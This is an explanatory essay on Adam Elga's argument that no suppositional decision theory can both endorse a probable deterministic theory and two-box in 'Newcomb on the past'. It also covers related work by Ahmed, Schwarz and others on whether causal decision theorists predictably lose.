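# Elga's "Confession of a Causal Decision Theorist" and the predictable losses of causal decision theory

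## What does Elga's paper ask, and what does he confess?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose rationally when you do not know how things will turn out. Its standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Philosophers who accept this advice still disagree about which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the option whose expected causal consequences are best. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), is the view that you should choose the option that, taken as evidence, gives the best expected outcome. The two usually agree, because when an act is evidence of a good outcome, it usually also helps to cause that outcome.

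In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, a short paper published in *Analysis* in 2022, Adam Elga (2021) asks causal decision theorists two questions. First, suppose you care only about speaking the truth, and you are confident that some deterministic theory is true. Someone asks you whether it is true, and you have to say "yes" or "no". Does rationality require you to say "yes"? Second, suppose you have two options and one causally dominates the other, meaning that it is better whatever the facts outside your causal influence are. Does rationality require you to choose the dominant option?

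Elga thinks a causal decision theorist is under pressure to answer "yes" to both questions. The first "yes" seems obvious even before you adopt a decision theory, and the second expresses a core commitment of CDT. He proves that no decision theory of the usual form can yield both answers.

### Newcomb's problem

The second question comes from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed what you will do. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected you to take both. You know all of this when you choose.

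| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT weights each outcome by its probability given that you take the option in question. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, then taking one box has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. So EDT recommends one box, and would do so for any predictor more than 50.05% accurate. Many readers of *Scientific American* did this calculation and thought it settled the puzzle. Writing in Gardner's column in the magazine, Nozick found that 89 of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the puzzle favoured one box and 37 favoured both (*Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, 1974).

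CDT rejects this calculation because your choice has no effect on what the predictor did earlier. The million therefore has the same probability, *p*, whichever option you are considering. Taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking two is worth $1,000 more, so CDT recommends two boxes for every value of *p*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several formulas for causal expected utility, and they all give this answer in Newcomb's problem.

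Another argument for taking both boxes, the causal dominance argument, needs no probabilities. The million is either there or not, and nothing you do now will change that. In either case, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking one, so on this argument you should take both. The word "causal" matters because dominance reasoning is safe only when your act has no influence on which case holds. The encyclopedia gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and wasted effort if he is going to fail, so he should not study. He overlooks that studying affects whether he passes.

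A stricter rule would trust dominance only when your act is not even *evidence* about those facts, which would block the argument for two boxes. Nozick considered this restriction and gave it up because of cases like this one. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of a painful genetic disease, and the gene for it also produces a bent for scholarship. The son somewhat prefers an academic career to professional baseball, but choosing scholarship would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the son's parentage does not depend on his career. In *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972, Stalnaker (1980) made the same point about acts that are mere signs of a good state: "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing them. He also accepted the uncomfortable corollary that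 once you have taken both boxes, you should bet that you will not find the million.

### Laws, the past and what you do now

Elga's first question concerns determinism. In the sense he needs, laws are deterministic if they, together with a full description of the world at any one time, entail a full description of the world at every time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, such laws, if true, and the state of the world in 1900 together entail that a man named Ted will go to the fridge for a beer during a football game. According to the same entry, determinism has no logical connection with what finite agents could predict, so the entailment holds even if no one could work it out.

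This is a problem for anyone who wants to evaluate options causally, as Schwarz (2014) explains in *Decision-making under determinism*. When you compare your options, you should hold fixed whatever is outside your causal control, which includes the distant past and the laws of nature. But if the laws are deterministic, they and the past together entail what you will do, so holding both fixed leaves only one act to consider. To imagine acting otherwise, you have to suppose either that the laws fail somewhere or that the world was already different in 1900.

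Elga's cases presuppose that a person who believes in deterministic laws can still sensibly ask what to do, as many philosophers think she can. They also rely on the possibility that she is wrong about the laws.

### Two cases about raising your hand

Elga calls the first case "Betting on the laws". Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic regularities, such as those of a deterministic version of Newtonian mechanics, are exceptionless laws of nature. (He writes "exceptionless" to rule out the view that a deterministic law can have occasional violations.) Your evidence supports D, so you give it a probability above one half. You can endorse D by raising your hand or deny it by keeping your hand down. You care only about being right, and you are certain that neither choice will affect whether D is true or anything that happened long ago.

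| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand (endorse D) | 1 | 0 |
| Keep your hand down (deny D) | 0 | 1 |

If you are 90% sure of D, and stay that sure while you weigh your options, raising your hand is worth 0.9 and keeping it down is worth 0.1. You would need a good reason to resist this. You could say that the situation is impossible, or that someone who reasonably believes D, and knows that her bet cannot affect it, is not rationally required to bet that it is true. Elga finds little independent appeal in either reply.

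The second case, "Newcomb on the past", differs from the first only in your desires. Let H be the proposition that the world's state at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you now raise your hand. You greatly want H to be true, which is worth M units of utility to you. You also slightly prefer to keep your hand down, which is worth T.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | M | 0 |
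| Keep your hand down | M + T | T |

H is a claim only about the world in 1900 and leaves open whether D is true, so H alone does not mean that you are bound to raise your hand. If D is false, H can be true while your hand stays down, because the world need not have followed the laws that would have led from that state to a raised hand. If D is true, H is true if and only if you raise your hand.

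If M is a million and T is a thousand, the table is the one for Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the million in the box. The dominance argument also carries over. Either the world was in the right sort of state in 1900 or it was not, and you have no influence over which. Either way, you get T more by keeping your hand down, so keeping your hand down corresponds to taking two boxes.

The predictor in the original story makes your choice good evidence about something your choice cannot affect. This case has no predictor, but deterministic laws play the same role. If you are confident of D, then raising your hand is strong evidence that H is true, and H is about a time before you were born. Schwarz (2021), in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, says that the corresponding proposition in his own version of the case is in effect a prediction of what you will do. Fusco, in *Absolution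 of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2024), goes further and treats the laws themselves as the predictor, with the initial conditions of the world as input.

Because Elga's case has no predictor, it avoids an objection people sometimes make to Newcomb's problem, that only a crank would believe an almost infallible being had already guessed her choice. Believing in deterministic laws takes no such credulity, as Ahmed points out about a close relative of this case in the manuscript *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Elga's case is still strange because of the agent's desires, since hardly anyone cares for its own sake what the state of the world in 1900 entails about her hand. Elga notes that one could appeal to these "eccentric" values to make an unwelcome verdict about the case easier to accept.

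The pairing is also odd because you have exactly the same opinions in both cases but want different things, so in at least one case you must be ignorant or mistaken about your own desires. Elga offers two responses. Perhaps rationality requires you to maximise expected utility even when you do not fully know your own values. Or one can define the probabilities over possibilities that leave out your values, and then you need not be mistaken about anything.

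### Three claims that cannot all be true

Elga applies the two "yes" answers to specific cases and names the resulting claims Bet and Two-box. Bet is the claim that "Betting on the laws" is possible and that you should endorse D in it. Two-box is the claim that "Newcomb on the past" is possible and that you should keep your hand down in it.

Bet should appeal to nearly anyone, whereas the pressure to accept Two-box falls on people who already sympathise with CDT, and evidential decision theorists are happy to reject it. Perhaps surprisingly for a critic, Schwarz finds it plain that you should affirm a theory for which you have strong evidence, and he leans towards the two-boxer's answer in his version of the second case, though he admits his intuitions there are weak. Elga's result troubles causal decision theorists who share both reactions.

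The third claim, Suppositional, is that some suppositional decision theory, perhaps one that nobody has thought of yet, gets all cases of both sorts right. A suppositional theory scores an option by averaging the values of the possibilities in which you take it, weighted by the probabilities you give them on the supposition that you take it. EDT and the best-known versions of CDT all work this way, but they differ in how they handle the supposition.

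Bet, Two-box and Suppositional are jointly inconsistent, as Elga proves in a few lines of algebra. They conflict because a theory has to get both cases right with a single way of supposing. To get the first case right, it has to keep D probable enough whether you imagine raising your hand or keeping it down, which amounts to holding the laws fixed. To get the second right, it must not make H any likelier when you imagine raising your hand, which amounts to holding the past fixed.

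Elga acknowledges that most of the cases are not his own. "Betting on the laws" comes, with some changes, from the philosopher Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013). "Newcomb on the past" is a variant of Ahmed's "Betting on the past", in which the stakes are sums of money. Ahmed presented both originals together in a chapter on deterministic cases in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He had also shown that many existing versions of CDT could not handle them. Elga likens that procedure to a game of whack-a-mole, because however many versions Ahmed knocked down, a defender could hope that the next one would survive. Elga adds the general proof, which covers every suppositional theory, including those nobody has written down.

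### The confession

Elga and Ahmed also draw different conclusions. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false. Elga concludes that causal decision theorists must either answer "no" to one of his two questions or give up suppositional decision theories, and that giving those up could still leave them with a less familiar kind of causal theory. He surveys what he considers viable ways to reject each of the three claims, says that each way has its own difficulties, and does not choose among them.

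In the paper's last sentence, Elga confesses that the independent appeal of each claim "makes me wish I did not have to choose", though he remains a causal decision theorist. The paper's epigraph is Reinhold Niebuhr's prayer for the serenity to accept what one cannot change, the courage to change what one can, and the wisdom to tell them apart. The prayer is close to a statement of what CDT requires, and Elga's result is about how hard that requirement becomes to follow when two things you cannot change together determine something you can.

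The paper does not admit that causal decision theorists lose out, though its title might suggest that it does. In it, no bookmaker exploits an agent, and no series of trades leaves anyone poorer. Nor does Elga argue that a causal decision theorist should accept her losses as a consequence of choosing rationally. He never mentions the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, which holds that CDT must be wrong because its followers predictably end up poorer in Newcomb problems, but his cases could be used to support it. Although Elga doesn't draw this inference, if you are confident of D and you keep your hand down, you should expect H to be false, and so expect to come away with T when you greatly wanted M.

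## Why can no standard theory answer yes to both questions?

Elga has to say what all standard theories have in common before he can rule out the ones nobody has written down yet. He takes his answer from the philosopher James Joyce, who showed in a 1999 book that evidential and causal theories are special cases of a single scheme.

In symbols, P is the probability function that represents your opinions, and P_A gives your probabilities on the supposition that you take option A. The value of A is then

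U(A) = the sum, over all possible worlds w, of P_A(w) × v(w)

Here v(w) is how much you value the world w, and you should choose an option with the highest U. A supposition function is the rule that turns P into P_A. The only conditions are that P_A must obey the laws of probability, so its values are non-negative and add up to 1, and that it must give A probability 1, since A is what you are supposing.

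The best-known theories differ only in which supposition function they use:

| Theory | Probability of X on the supposition that you do A |
|---|---|
| EDT | P(X given A) |
| Counterfactual CDT | P(if you were to do A, X would be true) |
| Partition-based CDT | P(K) × P(X given A and K), summed over every K |

EDT treats supposing that you do A like learning that you do A, which is called conditionalising. Causal theories treat it like bringing A about. Fusco illustrates the difference with watches. If you learn that you own a Rolex rather than a Timex, you have good evidence that you are rich, because mostly rich people buy Rolexes. But if you bring it about that you own a Rolex, you make yourself poorer.

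The counterfactual version of CDT, which goes back to Stalnaker and to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, captures this with "if I were to" conditionals. The partition-based version divides the possibilities into what David Lewis called dependency hypotheses, the Ks in the table. Each one describes how the things you care about do and don't depend causally on your act (Williamson and Sandgren 2021, *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*). You leave the probability of each K as it was and ask how likely X is given both K and the act. In Newcomb's problem the Ks are "the million is there" and "the million is not there", and the formula favours taking both boxes.

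If you use a different kind of conditional, or divide up the possibilities differently, you generally get a new theory that still fits the scheme. This is why a proof about the scheme applies to so many theories.

### The proof

D (the deterministic laws) and H (the claim that the state of the world in 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand) divide the possibilities into four cells. Elga uses letters for the probabilities that a theory gives them:

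| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros hold for every supposition function. If D is true, then D and the state of the world in 1900 entail whatever you in fact do. So if D is true and you raise your hand, the world in 1900 was in a state that, with D, entails that you raise it, which is to say that H is true. No possible world, then, is one in which you raise your hand, D is true and H is false, or one in which D and H are both true and you don't raise it. Since P_A gives all of its probability to worlds in which you do A, it gives zero to any cell that A rules out.

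Now take "Betting on the laws". Raising your hand pays 1 if D is true, so it is worth a. Keeping it down pays 1 if D is false, so it is worth d + f. Bet says that you should raise your hand, which requires

(1) a > d + f.

In "Newcomb on the past", raising your hand pays M if H is true, so it is worth M(a + b). Keeping it down also pays M if H is true, and it pays T in any case, so it is worth Md + T. Two-box says that you should keep your hand down, which requires M(a + b) < Md + T, or equivalently a + b − d < T/M. Two-box is meant to hold for all positive values of M and T, including a huge M and a tiny T. So a + b − d has to be smaller than every positive number, which means that it is zero or less:

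(2) a ≤ d − b.

Together, (1) and (2) imply that d + f < d − b, so b + f < 0. But b and f are probabilities, so neither can be negative.

The conflict can also be shown without the algebra. Two-box requires H to be no more likely supposing you raise your hand than supposing you keep it down. But if your hand stays down, H can be true only if D is false. So the probability of H supposing you raise your hand, which is at least a, can't exceed the probability that D is false supposing you keep it down. Denying D is therefore at least as good a bet as endorsing it, however confident of D you were initially.

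### An example with numbers

These figures are illustrative and do not come from Elga's paper. Suppose you are 90% sure of D and think you are as likely to raise your hand as not. If D is true, H is true exactly when you raise your hand, so the 0.9 divides into 0.45 for raising it with H true and 0.45 for keeping it down with H false. The four combinations of your act and H split the remaining 0.1 equally, at 0.025 each. Let M be 1,000,000 and T be 1,000.

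| How you suppose | Endorse D | Deny D | Raise hand (for M) | Keep hand down (for T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalise | 0.9 | 0.1 | 950,000 | 51,000 |
| Hold H fixed | 0.474 | 0.526 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Hold D fixed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 950,000 | 51,000 |

The first two columns of figures are for "Betting on the laws" and the last two are for "Newcomb on the past". To satisfy both Bet and Two-box, a theory would need the larger number in the first pair to be under "Endorse D" and the larger number in the second pair to be under "Keep hand down", but no row has both.

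Conditionalising on the act means dividing by its probability, 0.5, so a is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, while b, c, d and f are each 0.05. Endorsing D is then the right bet by a wide margin. But H has a probability of 0.95 if you raise your hand and 0.05 if you don't, so EDT recommends raising it for the million.

In the second row, the Ks are H and not-H, each with a probability of 0.5 whatever you do. Keeping your hand down now wins by exactly T, as the two-boxer wants. The trouble is in "Betting on the laws", where denying D comes out better whether or not H is true. Schwarz explains why. If H is true, keeping your hand down guarantees that D is false, so you are certain to be right in denying it, whereas raising your hand gives you a probability of only about 0.947 of being right. If H is false, you are certain to be wrong if you raise your hand, but have about a 5% chance of being right if you keep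 it down.

In the third row the Ks are D and not-D. The figures match those for conditionalising because, in this example, your act is no evidence about whether D is true. So a causal decision theorist who holds only the laws fixed agrees with EDT here, and raises her hand for the million.

### What the proof assumes

The step to (2) requires Two-box to hold for *all* positive stakes. For one fixed pair of stakes, (1) still holds, but (2) is replaced by the weaker condition a + b − d < T/M, and both verdicts are possible if b + f is below T/M. In the example, EDT would satisfy both if T were above 900,000, because the reward for keeping your hand down would then outweigh the bad news about H. But a reward that large is hardly the slight preference that the case describes, and it has nothing to do with causal dominance.

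With a million and a thousand at stake, a theory could still recommend both acts, but only if it valued endorsing D over denying it by a margin of less than T/M, or 0.001. Someone who is 90% sure of D would expect the margin to be about 0.8. In any case, the dominance argument for keeping your hand down doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, so anyone who accepts Two-box because of that argument has no reason to limit it to certain stakes.

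The proof also assumes a shared prior, meaning that you have the same P in both cases. Otherwise the a in (1) need not be the a in (2), and nothing follows from combining them. The step to (2) also needs a shared prior, because it holds a, b and d fixed while M and T vary. Elga builds this assumption into his description of the cases, which is natural if P reflects your evidence about laws and history. Fusco accepts the algebra but challenges the assumption, arguing that the prizes on offer can rationally change your opinions before you act.

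A theory also may not change its way of supposing from one case to the next. Otherwise, it could hold D fixed in "Betting on the laws", which favors Bet by 0.9 to 0.1, and hold H fixed in "Newcomb on the past", which favors Two-box by 501,000 to 500,000. Elga excludes this by definition, since he counts a partition-based theory as suppositional only if the partitions it uses for different decisions always produce the same supposition function. But some causal decision theorists may think it natural to choose a partition to suit the decision. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* defends a theory in which context helps to settle what you hold fixed.

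The proof uses only the verdicts, the laws of probability and the two empty cells. It assumes nothing about what causation is, what makes a counterfactual true or whether you are free.

### Holding the laws and the past fixed together

Causal decision theorists tell you to hold fixed what you cannot influence, which here means both H and D. Elga proves that if P(D) is above one half, no supposition function can hold both fixed. He credits the idea behind the argument to Solomon's *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* (2021).

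A proposition is suppositionally independent of your choice if supposing any option leaves its probability unchanged. For H, this means that a + b = P(H) = d, and for D, that a = P(D) = e. Substituting these into d + e + f = 1 gives 2a + b + f = 1, so a, which is P(D), can be at most one half.

When you suppose that you raise your hand, every D-world is an H-world, so P(D) can be no larger than P(H). When you suppose that you keep it down, every D-world is a not-H-world, so P(D) can be no larger than 1 − P(H). Adding the two limits gives 2P(D) ≤ 1, so P(D) can be at most 0.5, but in the example it is 0.9. If D and H each had a probability of exactly one half, both limits would just be met.

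This result shows that nobody who believes in D can carry out the usual causalist instruction if they apply it to the laws and the past together. The result does not depend on Bet or Two-box, or on any claim about what you should do.

A partition-based theorist who tries anyway, using the four cells of H and D as her Ks, needs probabilities conditional on your raising your hand while D is true and H is false. No possible world fits that description, so these probabilities are undefined. Yet in the example she must give the cell where D is true and H is false a weight of 0.45, its unconditional probability. Solomon argues that the same problem arises whenever you think your choice might be predetermined. The reasoning for two boxes gives positive weight to inconsistent combinations of act and state, which have no sensible utility, so the expected utility of the act is undefined.

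### How Ahmed's refutations differ

Ahmed had already argued in 2013 that his objection applied to every existing version of CDT. But he and other critics had to show this from the details of particular versions. Williamson and Sandgren reconstruct his argument against the counterfactual version, which uses Lewis's account of what would have happened. On that account, the nearest world in which you act differently has the same past as ours until shortly before the act, when a small "miracle" breaks our laws of nature and allows the different act.

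If you would win by endorsing D, you would also win by denying it. Suppose first that you endorse D and win. Then D is true, and D and the past together determined that you would endorse it. The nearest world in which you deny D has the same past, so D must be false there, and your denial is correct. Now suppose that you deny D but would have won by endorsing it. Then D is true in the nearest world in which you endorse it, and that world shares our past. If D were also true in our world, you would have endorsed it. You didn't, so D is false and your denial wins.

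So you can never be more confident that you would win by endorsing D than that you would win by denying it. In the numerical example, under this version of CDT, endorsing D has a value of at most 0.475 and denying it has a value of at least 0.525.

A defender can reply by changing the account of counterfactuals. The philosopher Cian Dorr proposes that the nearest worlds keep our laws perfectly and differ slightly in their past. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, agrees that CDT would then endorse D, but devises another bet as a counterexample to the revised theory. You are certain of determinism, and you bet on whether the laws and the actual state of the universe at noon yesterday together necessitate that you keep your arm down.

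| | They do | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

You know you will win $1 if you keep your arm down and lose $1 if you raise it, because the laws and yesterday's state determine what you do. But the revised theory holds the laws fixed, and the bet concerns what those laws imply about one particular state. The theory therefore gives each column the same probability whatever you do, and recommends raising your arm because that pays more in both.

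The manuscript *Causal Decision Theory is false* also starts from a particular version of CDT. Ahmed counts at least five formulations and works with Gibbard and Harper's. He says the others agree with it about his case because any theory worth calling causal must respect dominance. That reasoning applies to far more than one formulation, but it concerns only the bet about the past. It doesn't show that a theory that respects dominance there must also get the bet on the laws wrong.

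Elga's proof supplies that link, and it applies directly to the revised theory that keeps the laws fixed. If D remains probable both when you suppose that you raise your hand and when you suppose that you keep it down, then H must be much more likely on the first supposition. So the revised theory satisfies Bet and recommends raising your hand in "Newcomb on the past" when M is large enough compared with T.

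## Do causal decision theorists predictably lose, and does that count against them?

In "Newcomb on the past", a causal decision theorist only ends up with less than she might have had, but in Ahmed's "Betting on the Past" she is certain to lose money. In Ahmed's case, Suzie, a determinist, must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past and the laws of nature determine that she takes Bet 2. The payoffs are the same as in Kment's bet.

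| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Nothing Suzie does now affects the past or the laws, so CDT evaluates both bets using the same probability, *p*, for P. Bet 1 is then worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1 dollars, and Bet 2 is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10. Bet 1 is therefore worth $9 more whatever *p* is, so CDT recommends it. But Suzie knows that if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1.

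In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed reports that everyone he tried this on, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2, though the causalists among them insisted that CDT doesn't really recommend Bet 1. People agree far less about Newcomb's problem. Ahmed also argues that, among the possibilities a causalist considers, Suzie wins Bet 1 only in those where something breaks the actual laws. So taking Bet 1 amounts to betting at 10 to 1 that the laws are about to fail, when she is certain that they won't.

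Schwarz thinks that much of the case's force comes from how Ahmed words P and how anyone would settle the bet. In the loose version, P is the proposition that the past causes Suzie to take Bet 2. This implies that she takes Bet 2, so she can make P false by taking Bet 1. P is then within her control, and CDT also implies that she should take Bet 2.

Ahmed's more careful version concerns what the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, determines given the *actual* laws. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz objects that "actual" is ambiguous, and compares a bet that everything is just as it actually is. That sounds like a bet you can't lose, yet if you had bet against it, you would have won, because your bet would have been different from what it actually is. Schwarz complains that we judge Suzie's bet on one reading of "actual" and work out CDT's advice on the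 other.

Someone would also have to find out whether P is true, and the obvious way is to watch which bet Suzie takes. Her payoff would then depend on her act rather than on the distant past, so CDT would again recommend Bet 2.

Elga's version avoids both problems. H is about a specified theory, D, rather than "the actual laws", and you care about H for its own sake, so nobody has to settle a bet. But a bad result is no longer certain, because D may be false. In the earlier example, where you are 90% sure of D, H still has a 5% chance of being true if you keep your hand down.

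### The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument

Whether such results count against CDT is an old question about Newcomb's problem. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a version of the argument by Ahmed and Huw Price, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxers do better on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
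4. So CDT commits you to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box.

Causalists can grant that one-boxers end up richer but deny that this is because they choose better. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, imagines a variant in which an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that you have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and almost always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and almost always gets $1,000. Blue ends up richer even though he leaves $1,000 behind each time and Green takes all the money available to him. According to Wells, the predictor in Newcomb's problem likewise gives one-boxers a better set of options.

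Wells allows that wealth can be a sign of rationality. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and you can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, people who take it for free gain $1,000 and people who pay lose $2,000. Everyone has the same chance of getting the cheque, so the people who pay end up poorer on average because they choose badly.

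A causalist could defend Suzie in the same way, though Wells doesn't discuss her. If she takes Bet 1, P is false, so Bet 2 would have cost her $10 and she did well to lose only $1. This is harder to accept than the defence of two-boxing, because a few two-boxers do get $1,001,000 when the predictor is fallible, whereas determinism guarantees that nobody in Suzie's position ever wins or loses $10. If those two outcomes are excluded, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 wins $1, so even CDT would recommend Bet 2. Ahmed replies that a causalist can't exclude them, because CDT evaluates an act by what would happen if you did it, even if you are certain that you won't.

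Ahmed has also questioned the causalist's idea of an opportunity. Spencer explains his proposal in a review of a book on Newcomb's problem that Ahmed edited. You have a "C-opportunity" to get a prize if you get it by what you do, or if acting differently would have got you the prize or given you a real chance of it. You have an "E-opportunity" if your confidence that you will get the prize depends on what you currently intend to do. Two-boxers usually lack the C-opportunity to get a million, but everyone who faces the problem has the same E-opportunities, and one-boxers are richer. Ahmed argues that comparing people with the same E-opportunities is the right comparison. Spencer isn't convinced, because you could improve a poor person's E-opportunities just by deluding her into thinking that hard work would make her rich.

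In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) tries to show that a two-boxer can have had the opportunity to get the million after all. Jones can press button M, which pays nothing, or button O, which pays $1,000. A chip in his brain detects a state that always precedes a decision to press M. If it detects that state, a man named Black arranges for *both* buttons to pay an extra million. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. He could have pressed M, and Black made sure he could not press M without getting the million, so he had an opportunity to get it. The argument relies on a claim familiar from debates about free will, that someone like Black can remove an opportunity without intervening.

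A similar argument about Suzie, which Ahmed doesn't make, replaces Black with the laws of nature. Suzie can take Bet 2, and the laws ensure that she can't take it without winning $1. A causalist who thinks that Suzie is free to do what the laws and the past rule out will reject the second step, but this reply depends on a view about freedom as well as a view about money.

Weatherson takes a different approach and looks for a case where followers of EDT are the poorer ones. A player sees how a fair coin lands and publicly says "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has already predicted the player's plan for each result, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. These are the player's payoffs:

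| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should say "Up" after heads. After tails, EDT recommends "Down". The demon will have foreseen this and will correctly guess tails, so the player gets 44. If the demon had foreseen "Up" after both results, it would have learned nothing from the announcement and guessed at random, and "Up" after tails would have paid only 34 on average. But after heads, a player who always says "Up" gets 400 half the time. Dmitri Gallow defends a causal theory that recommends "Up" both times, and its followers average 127, compared with 42 for followers of EDT.

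If the 400 were below 60, followers of EDT would come out ahead. But the two theories disagree only after tails, and neither takes that number into account then. Weatherson concludes that the argument is about which theory you would have been best off adopting beforehand, and that a defender of EDT cannot coherently use it to show which choice is rational. Other causal theories agree with EDT about what to do after tails, so his example doesn't show that causalists in general do better.

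Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, thinks all such arguments beg the question. You can compare people's winnings only if they faced the same choice, and the two sides disagree about what counts as the same choice. Causalists hold fixed what is in the box and find that two-boxers do better, while Ahmed holds fixed what the agents know and finds that one-boxers do better. Schwarz prefers the causalist's comparison but admits he has no neutral argument for it.

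### The professor who keeps getting shocked

Before his "Confession", Elga wrote a comedy about this debate, *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020). In it, a potential donor tours a laboratory with Professor Causey, who keeps sticking his finger in what look like electrical outlets and getting shocked. Causey explains that he does this to reduce the shocks he receives.

Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches. If it predicts that she will touch it, it shocks her either way, but slightly less if she does touch it. If it predicts that she won't touch it, it doesn't shock her, and it plays a pleasant melody if she does. So touching the outlet is better whatever the outlet predicted. But the scanners are so accurate that nobody has ever heard the melody. Only experts in avoiding shocks get shocked, while children, cats and first-year students walk past unharmed.

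A week later, the donor meets Professor Evidentia, who tries to minimise the expected number of shocks that other people receive and therefore prepares to shock the donor with a stun gun. A device in the ceiling had predicted whether Evidentia would fire, and if it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave the donor 20 shocks the week before. So if Evidentia fires, the donor has almost certainly received one shock in total, and if she doesn't, 20. The donor remembers whether she was shocked last week and tries to say, but Evidentia covers her own ears. If Evidentia heard the answer, she would see no point in firing, and the device would have predicted that and given the donor the 20 shocks.

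The donor calls both professors irrational. They reply that their situations are the same apart from "inessential window dressing", and ask her what decision rule they both violated. In a note, Elga agrees with the professors. He suspects that the details mislead us in at least one of the cases. For instance, we may not fully believe that the outlets are special, and if Causey seriously doubted it, CDT too could imply that he shouldn't touch them. Elga concludes that an attractive argument for one box or two must come with an error theory, which explains why the opposite answer is tempting.

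This advice is harder to follow in "Betting on the laws". There is no predictor there, so you can't dismiss the intuition that you should endorse a theory you believe as confusion caused by a strange predictor. A causalist who wants to keep Two-box by giving up Bet would need another way to explain why endorsing D seems so obviously right. Elga doesn't draw this connection between his two papers.

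### Losing predictably and being exploited

Causey's shocks are predictable, but nobody profits from them. Exploitation requires someone who can profit by offering you deals that you accept. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each, of which you may buy at most one. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box you buy has a 25% chance of containing $3, so you lose $0.25 on average.

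CDT nevertheless tells you to buy one. The seller has filled at least one of the boxes, and you can't change which, so you must think that at least one has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. Buying that box seems to gain you at least $0.50 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this into a sure loss by having the seller offer, the day before, to cancel the sale for $0.20. You know that you will otherwise buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so you pay, though you could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

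In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a two-boxer always gets at least $1,000, and nobody loses money in Elga's cases either. Suzie does lose a dollar, and Ahmed says that a bookie could take one from her repeatedly, but he may be wrong about that. If Suzie were free to refuse both bets, CDT would favour Bet 1 over refusing only if she gave P a probability above 1/11. Once she noticed that she was about to take Bet 1, she would be sure that P was false, and would refuse. And as Schwarz's objection implies, a bookie who settles the bet by watching what Suzie does can't exploit her either, because CDT then recommends Bet 2. Ahmed's case shows that CDT can recommend a certain loss when you have to bet, which is bad enough, but it doesn't give a bookie an easy way to make money from Suzie.

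### Judging a theory by how its followers fare

Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) are among the critics who take CDT's predictable losses most seriously. According to FDT, you should choose as if you were settling the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out the theory in *Functional Decision Theory*, and Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend it in a philosophy journal, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's guess depends on what your procedure outputs, so FDT recommends taking one box, even if both boxes are transparent and you can see the million. In the transparent version, EDT joins CDT in recommending both boxes. If the predictor is reliable, followers of FDT usually find the million in this version, and followers of the other two theories usually don't.

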